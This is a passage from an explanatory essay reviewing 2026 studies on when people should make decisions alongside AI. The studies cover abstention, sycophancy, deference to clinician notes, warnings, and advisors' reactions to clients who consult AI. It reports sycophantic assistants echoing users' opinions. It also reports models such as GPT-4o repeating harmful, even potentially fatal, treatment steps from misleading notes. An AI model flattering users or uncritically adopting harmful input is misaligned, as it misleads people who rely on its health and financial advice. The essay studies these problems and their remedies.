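Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied which decisions should involve a person. They asked American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and paid them a small amount for each correct answer. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true. Participants could also search the web.

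In a first experiment, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When the estimate was 50%, no better than a coin flip, people were right 62% of the time. But when it was below about 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used this result to design several policies, which they tested on 2,000 other people.

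| Who decided | What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, on every statement | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People, on every statement | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, on every statement | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | Almost no information from the AI | 74.7% |

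The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Adding human judgment improved accuracy, but only on the statements the AI was unsure about. Leaving those statements to people helped more than showing them the AI's probability, which made hardly any difference.

The main problem was that people trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's probability would have raised it by only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, although this seems to have reduced the quality of their judgement only slightly. In earlier work, radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight, so a design that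 works for the public may not suit professionals.

When the AI decides the cases it is confident about, nobody can correct its confident mistakes. The policy still leaves those cases to the AI because people who overruled a confident AI were wrong more often than they were right. The human role also shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues project that accuracy on the statements would be 86.4% if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web access decided alone, 83.0% if people saw its assessments and made every decision, and 86.7% if people decided only the 13.9% of cases where their judgement helped most. These figures are calculated from how people responded in the first experiment, not measured in people using the newer model.

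A chatbot can do something similar by declining to answer some questions. If it declined to judge drug combinations when it was unsure, and sent the woman to her pharmacist, it would never contradict the pharmacist on the questions where it was most likely to be wrong. But withholding some advice may affect how readily people accept the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the selective AI's advice, apparently because they found it less tiring. People who did not consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less of it.

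In this experiment, the AI withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it advised selectively. The advice was always sound, so the self-rated experts benefited from accepting more of it. If the advice had been poor, the same effect would have hurt them. An AI that appears to advise selectively may gain unearned credibility, and it may put off the people most likely to need its help.

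Designers can also ask people for help without showing them the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People didn't become less accurate on the questions the model got wrong, so the paper's view of this gap as a sign of overreliance seems too strong. The gap didn't appear when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers.

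### Making assistants less eager to agree

The designs so far assume that the AI's answer is independent of the user's opinion, but a sycophantic assistant's answer partly reflects that opinion. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues provides some evidence that reducing sycophancy helps other people keep their influence, because users of the neutral chatbot kept a stronger preference for asking friends and family. However, a less sycophantic assistant is at a commercial disadvantage, since people who could compare versions tended to choose the sycophantic one.

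However, building an assistant that never defers to people would be a mistake. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of eight language models 61 difficult medical cases, first alone and then with a clinician's notes. Expert notes, which included the right diagnosis among several others, made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list it. Misleading notes, which left it out, made them 5.4 points less likely to list it. Some of the gain probably came from copying the notes, but an assistant that ignored clinicians would give up a large benefit to avoid a smaller loss.

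Misleading notes lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points but had almost no effect on the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated most of the harmful next steps in the notes, including 78% of those that physicians had rated as potentially fatal.

Lopez and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to tell the model that the clinician was uncertain. In the three models they tried, this restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. The second was to run a model 20 times on the same case and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. But it takes 20 times as much computing and could discard a good recommendation that the model makes only occasionally.

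These tests concern whether an AI heeds a human, which is connected to whether a user does. If the woman tells the chatbot what her pharmacist said and its answer changes, she can't tell whether the change reflects the merits of the warning or mere deference. She would learn more by asking her question in a new conversation without mentioning the pharmacist, then presenting the pharmacist's reason and asking what is wrong with it.

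Another proposal is that assistants should state the other person's case fairly, for example by explaining why the user's sister might have felt hurt. The evidence for this is thin. The critical chatbot in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues does not test the proposal, because it was instructed to condemn the user's behaviour, not to explain anyone else's. An assistant that has heard only one side may also invent motives that the sister never had, so it might do better to suggest questions the user could ask her. A proper test would follow pairs of people in a real quarrel and find out whether the person who was absent from the chat recognised the chatbot's account of their view.

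### Warnings and incentives

Simpler measures have mostly been disappointing. Telling investors that a chatbot belonged to a bank that might have a stake in their choice made no detectable difference, permanent disclaimers didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and a warning icon had no effect on people who didn't click on it. None of these measures identifies *which* answers to doubt. A vague warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so people who took it seriously would reject good advice along with the bad.

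Giving people a reason to be accurate works better. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying participants for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI and more accurate when they had its advice. Payment didn't eliminate the AI's influence, since people with AI advice still withheld judgement only 7% of the time. Chatbot companies can't pay users to be careful, but the result suggests that experiments with nothing at stake may underestimate how often people correct an AI about their own health or money.

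Another option is to prompt people to think. *First Impressions* describes work by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which combining an AI's explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Guided reflection takes time, though, and a user who wants a quick answer may skip it.

### Keeping advisors willing to object

All these designs depend on a person who is still willing to disagree. Gerri Spassova of Monash University and Mauricio Palmeira of the University of South Florida ran four experiments on how advisors react when clients also consult an AI. Each experiment had roughly 180 to 300 participants, according to *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026). Participants in the first experiment had real experience of advising, while those in the other three imagined working in fields such as travel,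 finance or nutrition.

Advisors were less motivated to work with clients who had consulted an AI than with clients who had consulted another human. They also saw these clients as less competent and less warm. This was true even when the client had used the AI only for background information.

In one scenario, described in Monash University's *Revealed*, participants imagined spending an hour helping a client plan a trip, only for the client to book it through another travel agent, either a human or an AI. When the client returned some months later, participants were less willing to give their time if the other agent had been an AI. Participants lost the sale in both versions, so that can't explain the difference. Spassova and Palmeira argue that advisors consider AI far inferior to themselves and find the comparison insulting.

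Participants were reacting to written scenarios, and the effect could fade in a long relationship or as checking with an AI becomes normal, though Spassova doubts that it will. A pharmacist also has a professional duty to warn a patient, whatever the patient has been reading, so the risk may be greater for corrections that nobody is obliged to give. A friend who spends an evening talking someone out of a bad investment, then learns that the person let a chatbot decide, may not bother next time.

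Spassova suggests that for now clients should not tell their advisors they have consulted an AI, especially in a new relationship. This may protect the advisor's goodwill, but it makes disagreements harder to resolve, as with the patients who hid where their questions came from. The woman might avoid both problems by asking the pharmacist why the two medicines are unsafe together and whether the dose matters. The pharmacist could then answer the chatbot's argument without having to compete with the chatbot. A chatbot could draft the question for her, though nobody seems to have tested whether advisors would respond any better to such questions.
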